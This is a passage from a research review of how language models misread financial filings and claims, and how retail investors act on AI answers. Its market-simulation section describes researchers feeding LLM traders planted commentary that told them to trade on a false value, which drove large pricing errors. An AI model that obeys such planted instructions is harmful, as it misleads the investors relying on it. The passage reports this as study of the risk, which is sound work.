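A model's verdict can also depend on who appears to be asking. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 144 claims about money from the fact-checking site Snopes, in English and in Chinese, Greek and Bengali translations. The models judged each claim first alone and then with a short scenario that did not affect whether the claim was true. A scenario might describe a retail investor who follows the crowd, a professional in a particular market or a company owner of a particular ethnicity and faith.

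The models' scores on true claims tended to be lower when the scenario involved a retail investor or someone who follows the crowd, or was set in an Asian market. Scenarios set in American markets tended to raise them. Hinting at a personality trait had a larger effect than naming it. Some descriptions had opposite effects depending on the person's role. For example, describing the person as an Arab Muslim lowered the average score when the person was a retail investor and raised it when the person owned a company. Larger models' scores generally varied less between scenarios.

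The researchers interpret the lower scores as a sign that the models were too sceptical. If they are right, an assistant that knows its user is a private investor may be more likely to reject a true statement than one that knows nothing about the user. But these were F1 scores, so a drop could also mean that a model had accepted more false claims.

The mix of claims is a bigger limitation. Only 23 of the 144 were true, so changing one verdict on a true claim shifts the share a model recognises by more than four percentage points. The imbalance also inflates the scores for false claims. The models scored above 0.85 out of 1 on these, but a program that answered "false" every time would score 0.91. The scores therefore don't show that the models are good at spotting falsehoods, and could reflect a strong tendency to answer "false". The claims were also rumours of the kind Snopes investigates,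 so the size of the effect on company statements is unknown.

### Clean accounts that models call wrong

The clearest evidence of false alarms comes from tests on accounts rather than prose. In *FINVERBENCH*, Panda (2026) took figures from the annual reports of 43 large American companies and asked models whether the balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement were consistent with one another. The main test had 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 in which Panda had changed one number.

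Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 95% of the 43 clean accounts as containing an error, and seven of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 43. Those seven also caught every real error, but a program that always answered "error" would do the same. Only Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors with no false alarms, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every account.

In 39 of its 41 false alarms, GPT-4.1 treated a partial list as a complete one and mistook a real difference with a harmless explanation for an error. For example, it added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory and got $18.2 billion, but the accounts gave total current assets of $35.0 billion. The addition was correct, and the missing $16.8 billion consisted of other assets, such as prepaid expenses, which Panda's simplified accounts did not list.

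The prompt probably encouraged this mistake by giving the models a checklist of relationships to verify, some of which hold only when every item is visible. Panda therefore presents the rates as results for one prompt, not as a general measure of the models' ability. But an investor who asks an assistant to "find the errors in these accounts" encourages the mistake in a similar way, and a table copied from a finance website often leaves out items too.

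Panda also built a conventional program to check the accounts against fixed rules. It had the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms as the imaginary detector with its 235 warnings. With 15 rules that always held in the clean data, the program raised no false alarms but missed 47% of the errors in the full collection. With 30 rules, it caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts.

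Part of Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score came from a flaw in the test. Changing $532 million by half a percent gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. Claude sometimes mentioned them in its explanations. When Panda rounded the altered numbers, Claude caught 79% of the errors instead of 100%, still without a false alarm. Accidental clues can therefore raise a score substantially, and nobody has run a comparable check on the fine-tuned RFC-BENCH systems.

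### True sentences that mislead

A company can also mislead investors without writing a false sentence, and models given only the passage usually miss this. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) includes 294 passages from company reports connected with SEC enforcement cases over accounting. All are labelled misleading, mostly because of what the company left out. GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1% of them. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before answering did best, flagging 24.5%.

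One passage came from the newspaper publisher Tribune, which reported that revenue rose 2%, or $131 million, in 2002 because of improvements in several parts of its business. It did not mention that two of its newspapers, *Newsday* and *Hoy*, were inflating their paid circulation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called the passage a straightforward factual description. That was correct on its face, but securities law can punish half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead because of what they leave out.

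A company's candour can also mislead a model. MQ Associates wrote that its number of centres had grown 7.6% a year while revenue in its market had grown 12.3%. GPT-5.5 took this admission of slower growth as a sign of balanced disclosure. But elsewhere in the same filing, the company had set aside too little for payments it would not collect. It later corrected its 2002 result from a profit of $1.2 million to a loss of $3.7 million. The researchers call this pattern "omission blindness", because the model checks for false statements but not for missing information.

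The models reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged a passage from the bank Premier Financial Bancorp because it gave loans of $332 million, which is impossible with total assets of $62 million. The actual misconduct was that managers had hidden loan losses and recorded fictitious loans. The models might not have flagged the passage if its numbers had been consistent.

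The low scores are hard to interpret because the models never saw the omitted facts. Nothing in Tribune's sentence about revenue reveals a circulation fraud, and an experienced analyst with only that sentence might also have called it unremarkable. The test also included no honest passages, so a model that called every passage misleading would have scored 100%. The scores therefore cannot show whether the Qwen model that flagged 24.5% was better than GPT-5.5 at recognising misleading passages or just more likely to flag any passage.

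GPT-5.5 flagged every clean set of accounts in Panda's test but almost none of these misleading passages, so it is not simply too quick or too slow to flag problems. The wording of the task seems to matter a great deal. Panda's prompt listed errors to look for, while the AuditFraudBench prompt asked whether a passage was misleading. The model had incomplete information in both tests, and it wrongly treated missing line items as proof of an error and the absence of an obvious lie as evidence of honesty. A more useful answer to the Tribune passage would have been that the sentence contains no obvious falsehood, but one sentence cannot show whether the company left out something important.

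### Scams that use AI

Criminals also use AI to deceive investors. In November 2026 the FCA (2026) published a survey in which a third of UK adults said they had seen an investment promotion in the past year that they believed used AI. Reports of investment fraud that mentioned suspected AI rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, according to Actuarial Post's *Check the firm before you invest as AI scams rise*. The reports record what victims and witnesses suspected, so part of the increase may come from people becoming more aware of AI.

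The average victim of investment fraud, whether or not it involved AI, lost £28,188 in 2025/26. Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) gives this average directly under its headline about AI scams. The headline and the average are both accurate, but a summary that merged them would give £28,188 as the average loss to an AI scam, and the FCA did not publish an average for AI scams.

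The losses also do not measure how much misreadings cost investors. Someone can watch a forged video of a celebrity and send money to a fake firm without any model having misread anything. The two problems overlap only when an investor asks an assistant about a fraudulent promotion and the assistant repeats the claims or calls them true. The FCA's figures do not count such cases.

Confidence is a poor guide to how carefully people check. Among adults under 35, 74% said they could identify an AI investment scam, but only 38% would check whether a firm had FCA authorisation before investing, compared with 73% of people over 65. The FCA advises investors to look a firm up in its Firm Checker and use the contact details listed there. Investors who do this do not have to judge from a promotion's wording whether it is genuine, the kind of judgement the models failed to make from single paragraphs.

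## What investors do with the answers

A language model's mistake costs an investor money only if the investor acts on it. The line "Halden to file in second half" does harm only if someone believes it without checking Halden's report, trades because of it, and ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise. For example, it does no harm to a reader who would have bought the same number of shares anyway.

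The uncertainties in each step multiply. Suppose that 1,000 people see a model's misreading, half of them believe it, four in five of those do not check it, and one in ten of those who do not check trade because of it. Then 40 people trade. If each of the three fractions were half as large, five would. Researchers have studied the steps separately, in different countries and with different tasks, and none of their studies follows one misreading from the screen to a loss in a real account.

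### Who sees the answers

Estimates of how many investors use these tools are higher when the survey question is broader. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that 19% of retail investors across 13 countries, and 30% in the United States, use AI tools to select or change investments. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, cites a survey in which 47% of retail investors had used generative AI to process financial information or inform a decision, and 28% did so at least once a week. That survey recruited people online and through a brokerage platform, so its respondents were probably keener users of technology than average.

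CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets* describes a study of more than 1.7 million questions about shares on one of China's largest AI platforms. Users typically began by asking for recommendations or about market conditions. About 40% asked only one question about shares, and 8.5% asked more than 20. They asked more questions around earnings announcements, especially once the news had made headlines.

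These users rarely asked for summaries of company filings. If investors elsewhere behave similarly, few ask chatbots to do the task that changed models' judgments in the study by Lee and colleagues. Investors may more often see such summaries without asking for them, in a broker's digest or above a stock chart. The Chinese users also reacted badly to long or complex answers and well to short, opinionated ones, which gives developers who adjust an assistant to please them a reason to cut qualifications.

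### What young investors say about AI

The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports an online survey of 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40, which the regulator ran on 24 July 2026. All of them owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these respondents, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for TV and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. The survey also found that 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on what AI told them. In addition, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong.

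The same people knew about the risks. Almost three quarters (73%) said that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check the sources it refers to. Some respondents must have held views that seem to conflict. If everyone answered both questions, the smallest possible overlap between those who would decide on AI output alone and those who saw the need to check sources is:

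38% + 86% − 100% = 24%

So at least about a quarter of the sample agreed with both statements. They may have meant that an AI answer is enough once they have looked at its sources. Or they may think they ought to check answers but often don't.

The survey can't show whether young investors open the sources, because it recorded attitudes and reported use, not what anyone did with a particular answer. The 86% is evidence that they have heard warnings about sources, but it isn't evidence that 86% of them do so. Sampling error alone could move each percentage by about four points.

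### Feeling more capable after a chat

People can also misjudge how much they have understood. Croom had 264 accounting students read two companies' earnings releases and answer questions about them. One group worked without AI, another read ready-made answers from a fictional assistant called FinGPT, and a third typed questions to FinGPT and watched it reply. Both FinGPT groups could get the same information.

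| | No AI | Ready-made AI answers | Chat with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in a later quiz, out of 10 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Self-rated ability without help, from 1 to 11 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 |

The AI clearly helped, but students who chatted with it learned less than those who only read its answers, and they rated their own unaided ability higher. Croom attributes this to the sense of control that a conversation gives users, which leads them to credit themselves with the tool's skill.

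The gain in self-rating was only about half a point, and it passed the usual statistical threshold only because Croom tested for a difference in one direction. A second experiment with 120 students found a similar gap that narrowly missed the threshold. A third asked 389 people with investing experience how willing they were to invest in the company. Contrary to Croom's prediction, chatting did not raise willingness more after complex questions than after simple ones. A further analysis found an indirect effect for complex questions, in which chatting raised people's confidence in evaluating the company and that confidence was associated with greater willingness to invest. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the quiz result.

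An investor who overestimates how well they understand Halden's report has less reason to open it. But Croom did not test whether the students who chatted would have checked less.

### What checking would involve

Direct evidence on checking is the scarcest of all. A test by the British consumer group Which? does show what users are up against. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, describes how its researchers put 40 common questions to six AI tools in September 2025. Experts marked the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. The questions covered money, law, health and consumer rights. Perplexity scored 71% overall, ChatGPT 64% and Meta AI 55%, according to Ashfords' *AI tools giving risky consumer advice, warns Which?*

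One question, "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?", contained a deliberate mistake. The limit for an ISA, a British account that shelters savings and investments from tax, was £20,000 a year. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000, which could have led a user to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. Meta AI did so despite coming last overall, so a tool's overall score is a poor guide to whether it will catch a particular mistake.

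The sources a careful user would check were often missing, vague or dubious, such as old forum threads. Good sources did not guarantee a good answer either. Which? found that Copilot cited Which?'s own advice in reply to a travel question and then ignored it. A user who saw the familiar name and did not check further would have felt wrongly reassured.

The models have changed since the test, and none of the published examples is about a company's statements. In the accompanying survey, about half of AI users, and two thirds of frequent users, trusted the information to a great or reasonable extent. Frequent users may have learned from experience that the tools are usually right, or they may equally have received more errors without noticing them.

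### How far advice moves a portfolio

Most people who say they use AI for financial decisions also say they act on its advice. Unlike these self-reports, experiments can show whether AI changes what people do, because researchers decide who gets which advice.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who bore the investment risk of their workplace pensions. Each person divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 products, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise the split. A simulation of the chosen portfolio determined a real bonus of up to 30,000 won (roughly $20).

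Choi and colleagues gave half their participants an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo, with 30% in one of the two riskiest products, and the other half a cautious one from GPT-4o, with 5% in that product. Both models were given the same table of products. Each model's answers also varied. The researchers asked each one 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o.

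The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where 0 was the cautious recommendation and 1 the aggressive one. After they adjusted for where people had started, the two groups ended 0.37 apart (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). The gap between the groups' final portfolios was therefore 37% of the gap between the recommendations. For the risky product, where the recommendations differed by 25 percentage points, an effect of typical size would leave the groups about nine points apart.

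Few people copied the advice outright. Most (81%) revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommended portfolio, covering about half the distance. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference. The aggressive advice led people to take more risk for a higher expected return, but it did not detectably change their portfolios' Sharpe ratio, which measures return above a safe rate for each unit of risk.

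Participants found it hard to compare portfolios even with all the figures in front of them. 27% said their original portfolio had offered a higher return and lower risk than the AI's, but Choi and colleagues calculated that only 3% of the original portfolios were at least as good on both counts. People who wrongly believed this revised their portfolios as much as the others did, but moved less towards the AI's portfolio. The researchers asked about the belief only after the decision, so it may not have caused the difference.

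### Sound and unsound advice

Neither Korean portfolio was obviously wrong, whereas an experiment described in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) deliberately gave some people bad advice. The team ran it with the Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian province's regulator, and recruited 7,771 adults in two waves. A short questionnaire sorted participants into growth, balanced and conservative investors. They then received a suggestion from a human adviser, an AI tool or a human using AI, and divided an imaginary $20,000 among shares, fixed income and cash. The table gives the average proportion of the money that each group put into shares.

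| Investor type | No suggestion | After a sound suggestion | After an unsound suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 57% | 63% (suggested: 80%) | 50% (suggested: 15%) |
| Balanced | 41% | 47% (suggested: 60%) | 35% (suggested: 20%) |
| Conservative | 35% | 28% (suggested: 20%) | 45% (suggested: 75%) |

In all six cases, the average moved six to ten percentage points towards the suggestion. Unsound advice led conservative investors to put about $2,000 more of their $20,000 into shares than similar people who got no advice.

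The team reports that people deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones. Much of that gap arises because the sound suggestions were mostly closer to what people would have chosen anyway, so it doesn't by itself show that people could tell the two apart. The balanced investors offer a fairer comparison, because the sound suggestion was 19 points above their unadvised choice and the unsound one 21 points below it. Each suggestion moved them by six points.

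The team had already met this problem in the first wave, where people seemed to follow the unsound advice more closely. The advice was to hold 20% in cash, but people held about that much without any advice, so a portfolio that matches the advice is poor evidence that the investor followed it.

People followed the AI about as closely as the human adviser, and the small differences could be due to chance. The percentages in the table combine all three sources, so they don't measure the AI's influence separately. Trust hardly reflected the quality of the advice either. The largest gap in trust between any two groups was 2.8%, between those who got unsound advice from the AI and those who got sound advice from the human.

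Over 90% of participants who had used AI for financial information said it had informed their decisions to at least a moderate extent. The report's discussion says 29% of Canadians already use AI in this way, but that figure applies only to the third of the sample who had used any AI application, so the share of all participants is about one in ten.

### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Trading data cover real money, unlike the experiments, but they show much less about what each investor did. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours. For each share, it compared private investors' trading in each five-minute interval of an outage with their trading in the same interval on the previous five trading days. The sample covered 2,340 companies.

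During ChatGPT outages, private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. Outages are unrelated to companies' prospects, so the drop is good evidence that some people were using ChatGPT while trading. The data did not include individual accounts or what people asked, so the missing trades might have depended on a misread forecast, a correct summary or a question about how to place an order.

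According to Singapore Management University, a study of ChatGPT outages found that trading fell about 30 minutes after ChatGPT failed, and fell more sharply for companies that had released news that day. The delay suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The study covered trading in general, so professionals may account for much of the effect.

He also found signs that private investors' selling was an overreaction when ChatGPT was available, as it affected prices only briefly before they reversed. Investors who sell during an overreaction get a poor price. But several of these estimates were only weakly significant, and they describe sellers as a group.

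### What false certainty about Halden costs

Suppose that Halden's shares cost £100 each. They will be worth £120 if the company files and £70 if it does not, and the chance of a filing is 60%. Their expected value is then:

0.6 × £120 + 0.4 × £70 = £100

At the same fair price, an investor who understands the uncertainty puts in £2,000, while another who has read in their app that Halden will file puts in £10,000.

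On average, the error costs the second investor nothing, because at a fair price both investors have an expected gain of zero however much they invest. But if Halden does not file, the shares lose 30%, and the misled investor loses £3,000 instead of £600. They have unknowingly taken five times the risk for no extra expected reward.

There is a 60% chance that Halden files. If it does, the misled investor makes £2,000 instead of £400 and may well conclude that the app gives good advice. The Chinese data suggest that this matters, since users kept asking questions when earlier answers had matched how the shares performed. A satisfaction survey after the filing would count the misled investor as a success.

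The average cost stops being zero once the price is wrong or trading costs money.

| Case | Expected result on £2,000 | Expected result on £10,000 | Result on £10,000 if Halden does not file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price £100, no costs | £0 | £0 | −£3,000 |
| Price £100, costs of 1% | −£20 | −£100 | −£3,100 |
| Price £110, no costs | −£182 | −£909 | −£3,636 |
| Price £95, no costs | +£105 | +£526 | −£2,632 |

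At £110 the informed investor would probably not buy, because the shares are worth only £100 on average. The misled investor believes they are worth £120 and buys, so the whole expected loss of £909 comes from the missing "may". At £95 the same mistake raises the expected gain, although it still multiplies the risk.

These amounts assume that the investor fully accepts the app's version. The Korean participants who revised their portfolios moved about halfway to the recommendation. If the Halden investor did likewise, they would invest £6,000 and lose £1,800 without a filing. However, a summary could influence the amount people invest more or less than a recommendation does.

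### Picking shares with a chatbot

The Halden calculation is hypothetical, so it can't show whether people who use AI do worse in practice. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) come closer with a live test in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, published by Spain's securities regulator. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index, the IBEX 35. They simulated buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest.

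They asked the model in three ways. In the naive prompt, they told it to act as a financial manager and score each share on its expected return over the month. The structured prompt specified six factors, such as valuation and financial health, with two measures and fixed weights for each. In the third approach, a person also reviewed the model's work and had it correct errors.

| Approach | Average monthly return above the index | Shares placed on the correct side of the index |
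|---|---|---|
| Naive prompt | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured prompt with human review | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The naive result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and ChatGPT's own naive portfolio trailed the index by 0.72% a month. A casual user who asks which shares to buy therefore seems to gain no useful advantage, but the test doesn't show that the answers reliably lose money.

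The returns from the other two approaches look too high to take at face value. A gain of 2.24% a month compounds to about 30% a year. The structured prompt placed hardly more shares on the correct side of the index than the naive one did, so the difference in returns depended largely on a few shares at the top and bottom of the list. The trial covered only ten months and one market. The human review could continue after the first trading day of the month, although the reviewers relied only on earlier information. The returns also depended on betting against five companies every month, which few private investors would do.

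The errors that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk recorded are more informative about ordinary use. One model was given a text that called a company "overvalued" and added a price-to-earnings ratio of 22 that was not in the text. Another used the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire, for the Spanish travel technology firm Amadeus IT. The researchers call the danger a "fluency trap", because a coherent explanation hides a wrong number. They saw fewer such errors as the models improved, but the problem remained in January 2026.

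### The case that these tools help

The strongest argument for AI tools is that private investors have little help without them. Koziatek (2025) points out in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* that anyone who trades around an earnings call has to analyse a large amount of company information quickly. Professionals have analysts and software to do this on the day, while most private investors have an evening at most. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* lists cheaper personal advice, access for people whom traditional advisers do not serve, and help with spreading risk among the potential benefits of AI.

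Experiments suggest that plainer language improves understanding. Croom's accounting students, who had less need of help than most people, scored about two points higher out of ten when they could read an AI's answers. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* summarises an experiment from December 2024 in which participants forecast companies' earnings for the next year. Compared with raw transcripts, AI summaries written for the reader's level of expertise made forecasts 18% more accurate for sophisticated participants and 7% more accurate for unsophisticated ones. People who used the summaries also earned higher returns, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by MIT News.

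These results probably understate one benefit, since participants in the comparison group got a transcript to read and many real investors would never open one. They may overstate another, because the calls dated from 2010 to 2022 and the model, GPT-4o, came out in 2024. Its training data may have included what happened to the companies after the calls, which could have influenced which points its summaries stressed. A model summarising a new call would not have that information.

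For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is social media rather than a filing. Mondaq's *Joining the club* reports a survey by the Ontario regulator of 655 Canadian retail investors, 35% of whom had made a financial decision on the advice of a "finfluencer", someone who talks about money on social media. These investors were 12.2 times more likely than others to have been scammed on social media. Following influencers may not have caused the scams, because people who spend more time on social media also see more fraud. Still, a chatbot that leaves out Halden's "may" is a better guide than a stranger paid to promote the shares.

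A chatbot may dissuade someone from investing in a fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* concludes that models were better than people at detecting investment fraud and at resisting pressure from investors who were already convinced. American investors reported losing $4.57 billion to investment scams in 2023, so preventing even a small share of those losses would offset the harm from many misread forecasts. Models failed to identify altered news from a single paragraph, but fraud is often easier to detect because the offer itself contains signs of it, such as a promise of impossible returns.

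Ontario's results suggest that AI advice can help investors as well as harm them. Bad suggestions led conservative investors to put too much into shares, but sound ones also moved growth investors towards a more suitable amount. A human adviser's bad suggestion had about the same influence as an AI's, and a human adviser costs more. On this evidence, the value of an AI tool depends mainly on how often its advice is sound, because users do little to filter out bad advice.

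Whether the benefits go mostly to small investors is in dispute. Koziatek reports that private investors' trading around earnings calls has looked more like that of institutions since ChatGPT's release, and takes this as a sign that private investors can compete better with professionals. The outage study described by SMU reached the opposite conclusion, that generative AI increases the advantage institutions already have. In the forecasting experiment, too, the more sophisticated participants gained more. These findings can all be true if private investors have improved but professionals have improved more. A small investor could then understand Halden's report better than before and still be trading against someone who read it faster and did not miss the word "may".

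## How errors reach markets, companies and regulators

An investor who buys too many Halden shares because an app left out the word "may" mostly harms themselves, since one order hardly affects the price. If thousands of investors make the same mistake at the same time, their orders could push the price up, and then even buyers who have never used the app would pay too much.

### When errors cancel out

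Suppose that many readers of Halden's report each estimate what a share is worth, and that a typical estimate is £10 too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the high and low ones largely cancel, and the average estimate is close to the truth. They cancel much less if all the readers relied on one model's summary. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate the two effects in a formula:

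Variance of the average error = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ *N* + ρ × σ²

*N* is the number of readers, and σ is the typical size of one reader's error. The average correlation between two readers' errors, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Adding readers shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. The typical error of the average estimate is the square root of the result.

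| Readers | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.25) | Identical errors (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1.00 | £5.07 | £10 |
| 10,000 | £0.10 | £5.00 | £10 |

The formula assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. That is probably untrue of errors from dropped hedges, because most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested raised the certainty of statements more often than they lowered it. If most errors make good news sound more certain, they add up even when readers use unrelated models.

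Ross and colleagues tested how alike real models are by giving seven of them 64 invented trading situations. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared the remainder. Averaging across any number of such models would still have left about half of a single model's variance in this remainder. More capable models were more alike, but models from the same developer were not detectably more alike than others, so investors who use apps from rival companies may get less variety than they expect. These comparisons rest on only 21 pairs of models, and the remainder can include sensible reactions to news as well as error.

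Errors also overlap only partly. In the test by Lee and colleagues, summaries from two different models led to the same judgment about three quarters of the time, so errors from different apps could partly offset one another. If investors meet the same mistake over several weeks, other traders can correct the price between orders. But company results come out at a fixed hour, and users of the Chinese AI platform asked more questions around earnings announcements, so any wrong answers would tend to reach investors at about the same time.

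### What it would take to move a price

Thin trading makes a price easier to move. In the earlier illustration, 40 of every 1,000 people who saw a misreading traded on it. If each of them puts £8,000 too much into Halden, as the misled investor did, together they buy £320,000 of extra shares. That would probably move the price if investors normally trade £400,000 of Halden's shares a day. In a company with £400 million of daily trading, a million people would have to see the misreading for the extra purchases to equal the same proportion of daily trading. A misreading can therefore move a small company's price more easily, but small companies also have fewer readers to mislead.

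A wrong price must also last long enough to matter. Anyone can correct a misread filing by opening it, so the error should be short-lived if professionals follow the company. A study by He of ChatGPT outages is consistent with this, since the price effects of private investors' selling soon reversed. Halden itself might be slow to respond, because the wrong line appears on customers' screens, where the company may never see it.

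The third condition is a shortage of traders who recognise the error. If misled buyers push Halden to £110, an informed trader can sell and help bring the price back to £100. This works less well if the informed traders use the same models. In *Agents of change*, a speech given as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Research includes reading filings, so a professional who places every order by hand could still act on a model's misreading.

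Ross and colleagues simulated a market with no such informed traders. Language models traded a single share alongside "noise" traders, who bought and sold at random. The share's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as they made up more of the market.

The researchers then showed every model the same market commentary in every round, which always claimed that the fair-value figure was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

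This test is closer to planted misinformation than to a misreading, because the commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower value. Nobody in the market could ignore the commentary and trade on the correct value, so the result is close to a worst case. Ross and colleagues did not report how the result differs between thinly and heavily traded markets.

### The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025

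Errors can reach markets quickly, as a misreading by people showed on 7 April 2025. That morning, American shares were falling because of President Trump's tariffs. Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied, "The president is gonna decide what the president is gonna decide." The Daily Dot suggests that people mistook a stray "yep" just before this for agreement.

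About two hours later, an X account with roughly 800 followers posted the earliest false report that Euronews (2025) could find. "Walter Bloomberg", a much larger account with no link to Bloomberg News, then posted that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. Hassett had neither confirmed a pause nor mentioned China. CNBC repeated the claim, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC.

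| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 10:18 | The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained $2.4 trillion in value |
| About 10:12 | Traders cheered on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| About 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg posted the claim |
| By 10:41 | After a White House denial, the index had lost $2.5 trillion |
| Close | The index ended the day down 0.2% |

*Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* (Wealth Professional) reports the market values, which come from Dow Jones Market Data, and Michigan Public (2025) gives the time of the cheers. The cheers seem to have started just before the Walter Bloomberg post, so that account probably spread the rally rather than starting it. Outlets reported different sizes for the jump, apparently because they measured it from different points. Fortune (2025) put it at over 7%, while The Journal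 put it at nearly 6% from the level just before the CNBC and Reuters headlines.

No evidence links a language model to the episode. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) attributes the headline to one person's misinterpretation, and AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) calls its origin unclear. By 10 April Trump had announced a real suspension of tariffs, according to a photo caption in GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'*. The headline was still a misreading of Hassett, although someone who bought because of it and held may have profited.

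The episode suggests that heavily traded shares are at risk too. Investors trade the companies in the S&P 500 heavily, and many professionals were watching that morning. But the claim affected almost every company, and traders could act on it in seconds, whereas checking it meant finding a two-hour-old television clip. The correction came within half an hour, which was too late to help anyone who bought at 10:18 and sold at 10:41.

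There appears to be no documented case of a share price moving because a language model misread something. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because an error in a broker's app appears on users' private screens and outsiders can't match it to the orders that follow. With the tariff headline, reporters could use public posts and broadcasts to trace the error back to one interview.

### Herding experiments

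Central banks are studying a related risk called herding, in which traders set aside their own information and copy others. In a US Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with four language models. Traders in groups of eight can buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100, or do nothing. Each trader sees the price, the earlier trades and a private clue that is right 70% of the time.

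The models followed their own clue in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They made the same trade whatever the clue in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and in those cases the models traded against the crowd. In many of their written explanations, the models valued the asset at 70 after a good clue and 30 after a bad one, ignoring what the earlier trades revealed. In one version, copying the crowd was the better choice in more than a third of decisions, but the models never did so.

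These results are reassuring about copying but much less reassuring about shared misreadings. Each trader's clue was drawn separately, so following it brought new information into the market. If investors all rely on the same app's summary of Halden's report, they can all make the same mistake without copying anyone. Models that pay little attention to other people's trades might also miss signs in those trades that the summary is wrong. Hansen and Lee deliberately left it to other research to study what happens when many traders use the same model.

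One of the researchers' variations did produce the same error in several models. The models behaved much as before when green marked a good clue and red a bad one. When the researchers swapped the colours, the models made very few rational decisions, apparently because the colours' usual meanings overrode those in the experiment. An unusual definition in a company report might cause a similar mistake in several models at once.

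Copies of the same model don't always make the same decision, however. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 model identical instructions. Each copy chose whether to withdraw its money from an investment fund, having been told that withdrawals would reduce what was left for those who stayed. All the copies withdrew when the fund was clearly weak and stayed when it was clearly strong. When the fund was between these extremes, the best choice depended on what the others did, and some copies withdrew while others stayed, even though the researchers had set the model to be as consistent as possible.

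The copies disagreed because they made different assumptions about what the others would do. Copies may differ less in their errors when reading a text, since the models Pawar and colleagues tested mostly repeated their hallucinations when asked again.

The ECB paper also tested simpler trading algorithms that learn by trial and error. These acted together much more reliably, but when the fund could fail, they withdrew even when staying would have paid better. Losses from failures built up over long training and gradually pushed them towards withdrawing. They also experimented less as training went on, so they had fewer chances to learn that staying paid better on average.

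Simulated share markets give mixed results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models mostly kept prices near the asset's real value, with milder bubbles than people produce. The models' final portfolios were also more alike than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found bubbles in markets made up only of AI traders, and changing the traders' instructions could make the bubbles larger or smaller.

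*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has tested whether AI traders herd more during a crisis. The Bank of England told lawmakers in April that its tests would focus on herding that could deepen a selloff, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to build a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) listed that work as ongoing in June.

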